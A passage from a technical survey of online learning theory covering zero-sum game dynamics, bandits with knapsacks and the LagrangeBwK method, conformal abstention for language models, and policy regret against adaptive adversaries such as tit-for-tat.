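The last row applies when each player sees the other's move after the round, as companies see their competitors' prices. In the game above, a row player who sees which column the opponent chose can estimate $\varepsilon$ directly, even if the opponent mixes equally. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) used this information to reach a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Their players estimate the matrix and recompute their strategies only about $\ln t$ times in $t$ rounds.

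With $d$ moves per player, Hait and colleagues' bound is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improved this to $\sqrt{d/t}$, which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors. With 10 moves per player, the improvement reduces the number of rounds needed for a given gap by a factor of about 1,000.

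In Zhang's algorithm, each player runs an internal learner and plays a weighted average of that learner's strategies, so averaging happens during play instead of afterwards. The internal learner needs the losses of its own strategy, but the player's observations come from the averaged strategy. The algorithm corrects for this with importance weights and, like Exp3-IX, adds a term to their denominators to keep them from becoming too large. The algorithm's guarantee holds only if both players run it, whereas a regret bound holds against any opponent.

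## How do games between algorithms solve problems that have no opponent?

Some problems with no opponent can be written as a zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives the solution. When a low-regret algorithm plays each side, the two algorithms' average play approaches an equilibrium.

Boosting, for example, combines many weak prediction rules, each slightly better than a coin toss, into an accurate one. Freund and Schapire described it as a game in 1996. Hedge's actions are the $K$ training examples. In each round, a learning algorithm receives Hedge's probabilities and returns a rule that is correct on examples whose probabilities sum to at least $1/2+\gamma$. An example has loss 1 if the rule gets it right and 0 otherwise, so Hedge shifts probability towards the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Over $T$ rounds, Hedge's total loss is at least $T(1/2+\gamma)$, and its regret is at most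 $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$. At least $T(1/2+\gamma)-\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ of the rules are therefore right on even the hardest example. Once $T$ exceeds $\ln K/(2\gamma^2)$, this is more than half of the rules, so their majority vote is right on every training example. With 10,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.1$, 461 rules are enough.

*Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) lists other uses of such games, including linear programs, maximum-flow problems, algorithmic fairness and privacy. The paper itself studies a bandit problem with limited resources.

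### Bandits with knapsacks

Suppose a shop has 100 items to sell and expects 1,000 customers, one per round. It offers each customer a price and sees only whether they buy. Half of customers buy at a price of 0.4, and one in ten buys at 0.9. The low price earns more per customer (0.2 versus 0.09), but it sells out after about 200 customers and earns 40 in total, while the high price earns about 90.

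In general, there are $K$ actions, $T$ rounds and $d$ resources. Action $a$ earns a reward $r_t(a)$ in round $t$ and uses $c_{t,i}(a)$ of each resource $i$, with all values between 0 and 1. The algorithm sees only the chosen action's reward and consumption, and it must stop when a resource runs out. Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, Robert Kleinberg and Aleksandrs Slivkins introduced this problem in 2013 as *bandits with knapsacks*, after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. It also describes an employer with a fixed budget who has to learn what pay workers will accept, and a website whose advertisers have each set a spending limit. In the basic version, each round's outcomes are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

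With limited resources, a mixture of actions can earn far more than any single action. Suppose there are 200 rounds and two resources, with 100 units of each. Each of two actions earns 1 per round, but action 1 uses a unit of resource 1, and action 2 uses a unit of resource 2. Playing only one action earns 100 before its resource runs out, while alternating between them earns 200. Choosing between them by coin toss earns nearly as much. An algorithm with low regret against single actions could therefore miss half of the reward, so the right benchmark is the best probability distribution over actions.

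### Turning the budget into a game

Three conventions simplify the problem. Rescaling gives every resource the same budget $B$. Time counts as a resource, and every action uses $B/T$ of it per round. A null action, which earns nothing and uses only time, lets the algorithm skip a round.

Let $r(D)$ be the average reward of a distribution $D$ over actions, and $c_i(D)$ its average consumption of resource $i$. The best distribution that stays within budget on average solves a linear program:

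$$\text{maximise } r(D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(D) \le \frac{B}{T} \text{ for every resource } i.$$

Let $v$ be the highest reward per round that this allows. No algorithm can expect a total reward above $Tv$, even if it knows the distribution of the outcomes. This is because, if it plays the null action after stopping, its expected average play meets every constraint, so it earns at most $v$ per round on average. In the example, each action can have probability at most 1/2, so $v = 1$ and $Tv = 200$.

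The corresponding game has one player who picks an action and another who picks a resource. The action player receives, and the resource player pays,

$$L(a,i) = r(a) + 1 - \frac{T}{B}\,c_i(a).$$

The last two terms add to an action's payoff if the action uses less than its share $B/T$ of the chosen resource, and subtract from it if the action uses more. In the example, $T/B$ is 2, and the payoffs are as follows.

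| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Null action | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An equal mixture of actions 1 and 2 has a payoff of 1 against every resource. No strategy can guarantee more, because no payoff in the time column exceeds 1. So the value of the game is 1, the same as $v$.

The game's value always equals $v$. A distribution $D$ that meets the constraints has a payoff of at least $r(D)$ against every resource, so the value is at least $v$. Suppose instead that $D$ breaks a constraint, and that the resource it overuses most is used at $s > 1$ times the allowed rate. Its payoff against that resource is $r(D) + 1 - s$. Playing $D$ with probability $1/s$ and the null action otherwise would meet every constraint and earn $r(D)/s$, so $r(D)/s$ is at most $v$. Since $r(D)$ is at most 1, $r(D) + 1 - s$ is at most $r(D)/s$, so overusing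 a resource cannot guarantee a payoff above $v$.

### LagrangeBwK

The shop cannot solve this game directly because it does not know the average rewards and consumption. Immorlica and colleagues instead have two algorithms play it repeatedly, using each round's actual outcomes. They call the method LagrangeBwK because the payoff is a Lagrange function, a standard way to replace constraints with penalties. Each round runs as follows.

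1. A bandit algorithm, Exp3.P, picks an action $a_t$, and Hedge picks a resource $i_t$. Neither sees the other's current choice.
2. LagrangeBwK plays $a_t$ and observes the reward and the consumption of every resource.
3. Exp3.P receives $r_t(a_t) + 1 - \frac{T}{B}c_{t,i_t}(a_t)$ as its reward, and Hedge receives the same number as its cost.
4. Hedge also receives the cost it would have had with every other resource.

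Hedge can have full feedback because the shop sees how much of each resource the chosen action used. Suppose Exp3.P has played action 1 too often in the example. Resource 1 has then given Hedge the lowest loss, so Hedge begins to pick it more often. Against resource 1, action 1 gives a payoff of 0 and action 2 gives a payoff of 2, so Exp3.P shifts towards action 2.

The outcomes are independent random draws, but the payoffs in the game are not. An action's payoff in round $t$ depends on $i_t$, which Hedge chose based on past consumption, and that consumption depends on the actions Exp3.P drew earlier. Likewise, Hedge's costs depend on $a_t$, which Exp3.P chose based on payoffs that Hedge's earlier choices helped to set. Each algorithm is therefore an adaptive adversary for the other. Hedge also faces an adaptive adversary when it runs on fake costs inside Exp3.

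Any bandit algorithm with a high-probability regret bound against adaptive adversaries can replace Exp3.P. A guarantee that holds only for independent random payoffs is not enough, even though the shop's customers are drawn independently at random. Immorlica and colleagues use this substitution to extend the method to problems in which the shop knows something about each customer, or picks a set of products instead of a single price.

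### The round in which a resource runs out

LagrangeBwK stops in round $\tau$, when some resource runs out, which may be well before round $T$. The proof needs both regrets to be small at that round. A bound on expected regret at each fixed round is not enough, because the same random draws determine both $\tau$ and the regret, so resources might run out in the runs and rounds where the regret is high.

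A bound that holds in every round at once, with high probability, solves this. Immorlica and colleagues derive one from an ordinary high-probability bound for round $T$. For any round $\tau$, they consider an adversary who behaves as the real one does up to that round and then gives all actions the same payoff. The regret stays constant after round $\tau$, so the bound for round $T$ also limits the regret in round $\tau$. The algorithm's choices up to round $\tau$ cannot depend on later payoffs, so the same limit holds in the real game. Allowing a failure probability of $\delta/T$ for each of the $T$ rounds keeps the total at most $\delta$. With 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, this replaces $\ln(1/\delta) \approx 4.6$ with $\ln(T/\delta) \approx 13.8$ in the bound, and the regret grows roughly with the square root of such terms.

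Now let $i$ be the resource that runs out, $R_1$ and $R_2$ the regrets of Exp3.P and Hedge in round $\tau$, and $L_t$ the payoffs in round $t$. Let $E$ be the error from using random outcomes instead of their averages. Then

$$\tau v - E \;\le\; \max_a \sum_{t\le\tau} L_t(a,i_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t\le\tau} L_t(a_t,i_t) + R_1 \;\le\; \sum_{t\le\tau} L_t(a_t,i) + R_1 + R_2.$$

The first inequality holds because the best distribution has an average payoff of at least $v$ against every resource, and the best single action does at least as well as a mixture. The other two are the regret bounds of Exp3.P and Hedge. LagrangeBwK has used at least $B$ units of resource $i$, so the penalties in the last sum add up to at least $\frac{T}{B}\cdot B = T$, and the sum is at most the total reward plus $\tau - T$. Rearranging gives

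$$\text{total reward} \;\ge\; Tv + (T-\tau)(1-v) - R_1 - R_2 - E.$$

Since $v$ is at most 1, the second term is never negative, so stopping early does no harm. The total reward falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of the two regrets and the sampling error.

The payoffs range from $1 - T/B$ to 2, which multiplies both regrets by about $1+T/B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total reward is therefore below that of the best algorithm that knows the distribution by at most order

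$$\frac{T}{B}\sqrt{TK\ln(dT/\delta)}.$$

This bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors when both the budget and the best reward are proportional to $T$. For 10 prices, a million customers and 500,000 items, $\frac TB\sqrt{TK}$ is about 6,300. With only 10,000 items it is about 316,000, which is more than the whole stock can earn, at most 10,000. Badanidiyuru and colleagues had already found algorithms whose regret, ignoring logarithms, is of order $\sqrt{K\cdot\text{OPT}} + \text{OPT}\sqrt{K/B}$, where OPT is the best expected reward. For 10,000 items this is at most about 630. LagrangeBwK has a much simpler proof and can use other bandit algorithms, but it is a poor choice when supplies are scarce.

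### When the outcomes are arbitrary

Immorlica and colleagues also studied a version in which a deterministic oblivious adversary sets the rewards and consumption. Low regret is impossible in this version because the algorithm must decide how much of its resources to save without knowing the future. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, 500 units of one resource and a single useful action, which uses one unit each time. The action earns 1/2 per round in the first half and either 0 or 1 per round in the second half, depending on the adversary's reward table.

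| Units spent in the first half | Total reward if the action later earns 0 | Total reward if it later earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 250 | 125 | 375 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 250 | 375 |

An algorithm that spends 400 units earns 80% of the benchmark's reward in both cases, and any other choice earns a smaller share in one of them. The *competitive ratio*, the benchmark's reward divided by the algorithm's expected reward, is therefore at least 1.25. With more phases of this kind, the best achievable ratio grows in proportion to $\ln T$ when the budget is small.

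LagrangeBwK still works here if one replaces the factor $T/B$ in the payoff with $T_0/B$ for a suitable $T_0$ and no longer treats time as a resource. Because the game is no longer fixed, the proof cannot use equilibrium and uses only the two regret bounds.

If a resource runs out, the penalties for it add up to at least $T_0$. By Hedge's regret bound, the total payoff is then at most the total reward plus $\tau - T_0 + R_2$. The null action uses no resources, so its payoff is 1 in every round whatever Hedge does. By Exp3.P's regret bound, the total payoff is at least $\tau - R_1$. The total reward is therefore at least $T_0 - R_1 - R_2$.

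If no resource runs out before the benchmark would have stopped, Exp3.P's regret bound applies to the benchmark's mixture instead. The mixture uses at most $B$ units of each of the $d$ resources, so its penalties total at most $dT_0$. The algorithm's total reward is therefore at least $\text{OPT} - dT_0 - R_1$, where OPT is the reward of the best fixed mixture.

With $T_0 = \text{OPT}/(d+1)$, both bounds equal $\text{OPT}/(d+1)$ minus the regrets. But OPT is unknown, so the algorithm guesses it at random on a logarithmic scale between $\sqrt T$ and $T$. The competitive ratio is then $\frac{d+1}{2}\ln T$, apart from regret terms. With one resource and a million rounds, this is about 14. Immorlica and colleagues also give a more complicated algorithm that restarts LagrangeBwK whenever its estimate of OPT has grown too much, and that achieves a ratio of order $d\ln T$ with high probability.

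Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, improved the ratio to order $\ln d\cdot\ln T$ and proved that no algorithm can do better. With 100 resources, $\ln d$ is 4.6, compared with 50.5 for $(d+1)/2$. Their method combines the consumption of all resources into a single cost per action, weighting each resource by a factor that grows exponentially with the amount already used. The algorithm therefore begins to avoid actions that use resources that are running low. Because the weights depend on earlier actions, the single cost comes from an adaptive adversary, and they use Exp3.P when feedback is limited to the chosen action.

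The logarithm of $T$ disappears from the ratio if the budget grows in proportion to $T$. Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2022) proved in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* that the ratio is then at most the largest possible consumption in a round divided by the budget per round. If an action uses at most one unit and there are 500,000 units for a million rounds, the ratio is at most 2. The same algorithm has low regret when the outcomes are random, without being told whether they are random or adversarial. Immorlica and colleagues had left both questions open.

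No algorithm can guarantee better than a constant ratio against the best fixed mixture, so later work changed the benchmark. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) compares the algorithm with strategies that pace their spending over the game. According to *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025), low regret is possible against benchmarks whose spending is not too far from even.

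### Constraints without a null action

Other constraints, such as an advertiser's minimum return on spending, are harder than budgets because doing nothing may not satisfy them. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) points out that the usual proofs assume an action that meets every constraint with room to spare. Doing nothing is always such an action for a budget, but other constraints may not have one.

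Without that assumption, low regret over the whole game is not enough. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) describes a game whose payoffs change after two-thirds of the rounds. With 9,000 rounds, the action player can have a regret of −6,000 by then. It can play an outdated action for the remaining 3,000 rounds and still end with no regret, while violating the constraints. Algorithms can avoid this by having low regret, with high probability, over every stretch of consecutive rounds. This is a much stronger requirement, and *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods* notes that the resulting bounds depend on some parameters more heavily than they should.

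One can also let the algorithm continue after the budget runs out and limit the total overspending. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) does this for a learner that sees some information before each choice. An adversary picks this information, and rewards and costs are random given it. The method controls both regret and overspending by reducing the problem to regression.

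### Language models that abstain

In the adversarial knapsack proof, the null action is useful because its payoff does not depend on how anyone reacts. Comparing an algorithm with this kind of action can also turn a regret bound into a limit on a prediction system's errors.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply this approach to a language model that may answer "I don't know". The system gives each proposed answer a confidence score and shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Users respond with a thumbs up or down but never supply the right answer. They may also react to earlier answers, for example by asking harder questions. The goal is to keep the share of shown answers that are wrong close to a target $\alpha$.

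Each of 1,000 possible thresholds is an action. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and abstaining has a loss of $(1+\lambda\alpha)/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda = \sqrt T$. With $T = 30{,}000$ questions and a target of $\alpha = 10\%$, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.994 and abstaining has a loss of 0.105. Answering therefore has a lower expected loss than abstaining if the chance of an error is below about 10.6%.

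The highest threshold always abstains, so it has the same total loss whatever the users do. Suppose the system answers $N$ questions and gets $W$ of them wrong. Its total loss exceeds that of always abstaining by $\big(\lambda W - (1+\lambda\alpha)N\big)/(1+\lambda)$, and this difference is at most the regret. So

$$W - \alpha N \;\le\; \frac{N + (1+\lambda)R(T)}{\lambda}.$$

The left-hand side is the number of errors above the target. Since $\lambda = \sqrt T$, regret of order $\sqrt T$ keeps this number at order $\sqrt T$. A high-probability regret bound ensures this in nearly every run.

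Lee and colleagues' algorithm, ExAUL, builds on Exp3-IX, which has a high-probability regret bound, and reduces its regret by reusing feedback. If the system shows an answer with a score of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have shown it too, so the user's response applies to all of them. If the system abstains, every threshold above the score would also have abstained. ExAUL updates the whole group of thresholds at once, dividing their losses by the group's total probability plus a small constant like the one in Exp3-IX. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln H}$ for $H$ thresholds, compared with $\sqrt{TH\ln H}$ for Exp3-IX. With 1,000 thresholds, this removes a factor of about 32.

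The guarantee is still loose for games of ordinary length. With 30,000 questions, $W-\alpha N$ is at most about 0.079 per question in 99% of runs, so a system that answers everything could have an error rate of about 18% when the target is 10%. With a million questions, this bound falls to about 0.014 per question.

In a simulation, one model asked GPT-5.4 about a series of passages and another judged its answers. With a target error rate of 10%, ExAUL had an error rate of about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. Lee and colleagues also simulated a user who saw the system's past decisions and chose questions to make it fail. The user first asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more often, and then mixed easy questions that the system was unsure of with hard ones that it was too confident about. The error rate still ended below the target,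 which was 20% in this test.

ExAUL missed its target when hard questions dominated. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of trivia questions and ran 60,000 rounds with a target of 10%.

| Share of questions from the harder set | Error rate with GPT-5.4 | Error rate with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The 13.8% is consistent with the theorem, which allows an excess of about 0.056 per question at this length. The guarantee applies to the stream as a whole, not to each kind of question. The error rate was roughly 16–21% on the harder set and 5–7% on the easier one, whatever the mixture.

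### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, such as "wolf or husky" for a photo, and limits how often the set misses the true answer. Standard guarantees assume that the order of the data does not matter, and most online methods assume that the system learns the true answer every time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops both assumptions. The system learns the true answer only if its set contains that answer, and an adversary may choose the next item in response to earlier sets.

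Each action is again a threshold, and the set contains every label whose score reaches it. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 15%, the loss is 0.8725 if the set misses the true label and 0.2775 if it contains it, plus a small term that favours smaller sets. Yang and colleagues show that the miss rate exceeds the target by at most the average regret plus a term that vanishes as $T$ grows.

A threshold of 0 produces a set with every label, which never misses, so here too one action's errors do not depend on the adversary. If the system misses $M$ times, its loss exceeds that of the zero threshold by $0.595M$, apart from the terms for set size, which become negligible for large $T$. Low regret therefore pushes the miss rate towards 0 instead of the 15% target, which makes the sets larger than necessary.

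Yang and colleagues use Exp3.P and reuse feedback as ExAUL does. If the set contains the true label, the system can work out which thresholds would have missed it. If the set misses the label, every higher threshold would miss it too, because higher thresholds give smaller sets. Their bound still grows with the number of thresholds $K$ and includes the term $4.15\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, scaled by the range of the losses. With 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, this term alone allows the miss rate to exceed the target by about 0.36, so the theorem guarantees little for experiments of that size. They suspect that a sharper analysis is possible.

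They tested their algorithm on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, with those numbers and a target of 15%. When the scoring rule changed over time, the algorithm's miss rate approached the target. An earlier method for partial feedback, whose guarantee requires independent data, did not adapt, and its miss rate kept falling. A full-feedback method, which always receives the true label, produced the smallest sets throughout. On a second task, predicting the noise of aircraft wings with a target of 10%, the new algorithm's miss rate stayed below the target but its sets were larger than the full-feedback method's, both with independent data and after the inputs changed.

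## Does low regret mean good play against an opponent who responds?

A player can have zero regret and still play badly if the opponent responds to its moves. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari made this point in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Regret compares the player's actions with a fixed alternative while keeping the opponent's moves the same, even though the opponent might have responded differently to that alternative.

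### Tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives nothing. Suppose an algorithm plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the algorithm's previous move. Since these are payoffs, regret is now the best fixed move's total minus the algorithm's total.

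| | Player's total | Best fixed move against the same opponent moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 (defect) | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 (defect) | 200 |

The player who always defects receives 5 once and then 1 in each of the other 99 rounds. Tit-for-tat defected in those 99 rounds, so cooperating against the same moves would have earned 3, and the player's regret is 0. The player who always cooperates earns nearly three times as much but has a regret of 200.

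An algorithm with low regret can't cooperate often in this game. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if the opponent defects, so an algorithm that cooperates $n$ times has a regret of at least $n$. Over a million rounds, Exp3's pseudo-regret on this payoff scale is at most 8,326, so on average it cooperates in less than 1% of rounds. Tit-for-tat copies the defections, so Exp3 earns at most 1.03 per round on average, instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values*, noted that standard bandit algorithms do not discover the benefit of cooperating with tit-for-tat, because they compare the two moves one round at a time.

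Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an algorithm can lower its regret either by reducing its own loss or by provoking the opponent into making every alternative look just as bad. Defecting against tit-for-tat lowers regret in the second way.

### Policy regret

*Policy regret* compares the player's cost with what it would have paid by playing one action throughout, with the adversary reacting to that action. If $f_t$ is the adversary's rule for setting costs in round $t$, then

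$$R_{\text{pol}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_t;\, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big] - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a;\, a,\dots,a).$$

Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 300 in 100 rounds and always defecting earns 104, so policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196 for a player who always defects and 0 for one who always cooperates. Against a fixed table of losses, $f_t$ does not depend on earlier actions, so policy regret equals ordinary regret.

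In the earlier example of the shop with 100 customers, always offering the discount costs 50 and always charging full price costs 100, so a shop that always offers the discount has a policy regret of 0. Its ordinary regret is 30, because charging full price would have cost 20 if customers had somehow still received all those discounts. A shop that offers 20 discounts and then charges full price has a cost of 10, so its policy regret is −40.

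### No algorithm can always keep policy regret low

If the adversary can remember the whole game, it can punish the first move forever. The proof has three steps.

1. Let $y$ be the action that the algorithm is most likely to choose in round 1, and let $p$ be its probability. With $K$ actions, $p$ is at least $1/K$.
2. In round 1, every action costs 0. In every later round, all actions cost 1 if the algorithm's first action was $y$, and all cost 0 otherwise.
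3. The algorithm's expected total cost is $p(T-1)$. Always playing some other action would have cost nothing, so the policy regret is at least $(T-1)/K$.

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the policy regret is at least about 1,000. The ordinary regret is 0 in every run because all actions have the same loss in each round. Learning cannot help because the only decision that matters comes before any feedback.

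A less extreme adversary can also defeat Exp3. In each round, this adversary sets each action's cost equal to the probability that Exp3 would give that action after the moves and costs so far. Exp3's expected cost in a round is then the sum of its squared probabilities, which is at least $1/K$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, its expected total cost is at least 5,000. If a player instead sticks to one action, the probability that Exp3 would give that action keeps falling, and the player's total cost is only about 83.

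### Playing in blocks

Both of these adversaries remember the whole game. An adversary has *bounded memory* if the costs it assigns depend only on the player's current action and the $m$ actions before it. Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round.

Against such an adversary, Arora, Dekel and Tewari turn an algorithm with low regret into one with low policy regret. The new algorithm divides the game into blocks of $\tau > m$ rounds. The original algorithm picks an action at the start of each block, and the new one plays it for the whole block. The new algorithm then passes the block's average cost to the original, which treats the block as a single round.

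To see why this works, compare the algorithm with always playing action $y$.

1. Suppose the original algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds. There are $T/\tau$ blocks, and each block's average cost stands for $\tau$ rounds, so the total cost exceeds the benchmark by at most $\tau R(T/\tau)$. The benchmark here is the cost of playing $y$ throughout each block, after the blocks that really came before it.
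2. After the first $m$ rounds of such a block, the adversary remembers only $y$. From then on, the costs are the same as if the player had always played $y$.
3. In the first $m$ rounds, the costs can differ by at most 1 per round, which adds up to at most $mT/\tau$ over all blocks.
4. If $T$ is not a multiple of $\tau$, the leftover rounds add at most $\tau$.

Together, these steps give

$$R_{\text{pol}}(T) \;\le\; \tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

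Longer blocks reduce the disturbance from changing actions but leave fewer blocks to learn from. If $R(J)$ is $C\sqrt J$, the first term is $C\sqrt{\tau T}$, and a block length proportional to $T^{1/3}$ balances the first two terms. For Exp3, this gives policy regret of order $(m+1)(K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. The algorithm does not need to know $m$. More generally, blocking turns regret of order $T^q$ into policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

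In a million rounds against tit-for-tat, a suitable block length is 113. The table shows the player's average payoff per round in one block.

| Move in this block | After a block of cooperating | After a block of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Defect | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Exp3 now receives much higher payoffs when it cooperates. By the theorem, its expected average payoff is at least about 2.87 per round, whereas without blocks it was at most 1.03.

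The two columns differ because a block's payoff depends on the previous block's move. The original algorithm therefore faces an adaptive adversary, so a guarantee that covers only fixed tables would not be enough. A pseudo-regret bound is enough because the proof compares expected costs with one fixed action at a time, so Exp3 works without extra exploration. If $m$ is known, the algorithm can omit the first $m$ rounds of each block from the average it reports. The reported costs then no longer depend on earlier blocks, so a guarantee for fixed tables is enough. This version also reduces the factor $m+1$ to order $m^{1/3}$.

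Poland and Hutter used a similar idea in 2005, with blocks that grow longer over time. Their method's average shortfall per round shrinks like $T^{-1/10}$, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for the later method. Ignoring constants, these rates give shortfalls of about 0.25 and 0.01 after a million rounds.

### Opponents who remember through their own moves

The batching theorem requires the costs to depend only on the *player's* recent actions. An opponent in a repeated game also sees its own recent moves, which can carry information from much earlier rounds. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) describes an opponent that reacts to the player's first move and then repeats its own previous move forever. This opponent looks back only one round, yet the player's first move determines how it plays for the rest of the game, as in the impossibility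 proof.

In *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018) reject a sliding window of memory for the same reason. They study opponents who forget everything at regular intervals, such as temporary hospital staff who might look at patient records without permission. The hospital audits each employee a few times before a new one takes over with no memory of the earlier audits. The hospital's regret then accounts for how an employee would have reacted to a different audit policy during their own stay.

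### Why the rate is $T^{2/3}$

No algorithm can improve much on the rate of $T^{2/3}$. The proof uses *switching costs*, which add 1 to the player's loss whenever it changes its action. An adversary with a memory of one round can impose them. A fixed action never incurs this extra loss, so policy regret is the ordinary regret on the underlying losses plus the number of switches.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* gave a lower bound on regret of $T^{2/3}/40$ when costs may drift outside the range from 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) then proved a lower bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\ln T$ for costs within that range.

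In the construction, all actions share a random baseline loss that changes every round, and one hidden action's loss is always $\varepsilon$ lower than the others'. A player who stays with one action cannot tell whether it is the better one, because the player sees only the baseline moving. The player learns about the difference only by switching, and needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches to find the better action. With a million rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the player must either switch about 10,000 times, at a loss of 1 per switch, or lose an extra 0.01 in most rounds. Either way, the extra loss is about 10,000.

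If the baseline were independent noise around a fixed average, the player could try each action for a long stretch and compare the averages, using very few switches. If it were an ordinary random walk, it would soon leave the allowed range. Dekel and colleagues avoid both problems by linking rounds at different distances. For example, the baseline in round 13 is the one from round 12 plus new noise, while round 12 builds on round 8, and round 8 builds on the start. In a million rounds, each baseline is the sum of at most 20 noise terms, so it stays in range. At most 20 links connect rounds before a switch to rounds after it, so a single switch reveals little.

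With full feedback, regret including switching costs is only of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Dekel and colleagues note that this was the first known case in which bandit feedback makes regret grow faster with $T$, not just with the number of actions. They also proved that for any bandit algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$, some table of costs fixed in advance makes it switch actions in almost a constant fraction of rounds.

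Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact order for fixed tables:

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\big(\ln(2+T/K)\big)^{2/3}},$$

as long as this is below $T$. Playing one action throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. With two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6. Gan's algorithm switches between two candidate actions at a random time within the block and gives more weight to the costs it sees just before and after the switch. A baseline that affects both actions has had little time to change between those rounds, so the comparison is more precise.

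### When regret and policy regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states that, against some adversaries with bounded memory, any player who keeps either regret or policy regret low has the other proportional to $T$.

In an example from Arora and colleagues, the player gets 1/2 for repeating an action it has just played twice, 1 for switching away from it, and nothing if the last two actions differ. They argue that only constant play does well, and that it has high regret because switching would always have paid 1. But a player who repeats the pattern A, A, B, B does just as well, alternating between 1 and 0 for an average of 1/2. Neither fixed action would have earned more than 3/8 per round against the same history, so this player has both low regret and low policy regret.

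Against tit-for-tat, a player cannot have both low regret and low policy regret. A player with low regret defects in nearly every round and earns about 1 per round, so its policy regret is about $2T$. A player with low policy regret must earn close to 3 per round. Tit-for-tat cooperates at most once more than the player does, so a player who cooperates $n$ times earns at most $T + 3n + 4$. To earn close to $3T$, the player must cooperate in at least about two-thirds of the rounds, and its regret is at least the number of rounds in which it cooperates.

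Arora and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if both players use *stable* algorithms with low regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last $m$ moves hardly affects its action probabilities. For Hedge and Exp3, these changes add up to at most order $m\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, so each player's policy regret is at most its regret plus a term of that order. With $m = 10$ and a million rounds, the extra term is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants.

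A stable opponent barely reacts to a few rounds of different play, so the benchmark for regret is nearly realistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both run Hedge end up defecting, and neither could have changed the other's behaviour by cooperating for ten rounds. But policy regret with memory $m$ counts only reactions to the last $m$ moves, so it misses slow reactions that build up over thousands of rounds. The argument also doesn't cover tit-for-tat, which reacts at once and so is not stable.

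Players with low policy regret approach a *policy equilibrium*, in which no player gains by switching to a fixed action, given how the others would react. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is a policy equilibrium, but the converse is false.

### Comparing with strategies that react

Policy regret still compares the player only with fixed actions. Liu and colleagues allow the benchmark to be a strategy that responds to the history, such as tit-for-tat. Their *repeated policy regret* is the player's total loss minus the total loss the best such strategy would have had against opponents with the same response rules.

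Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other. Over 100 rounds, each has an ordinary regret of 200. The best alternative strategy cooperates until the last round and then defects, which earns 302 instead of 300, so the repeated policy regret is 2, and it stays at 2 however long the game lasts.

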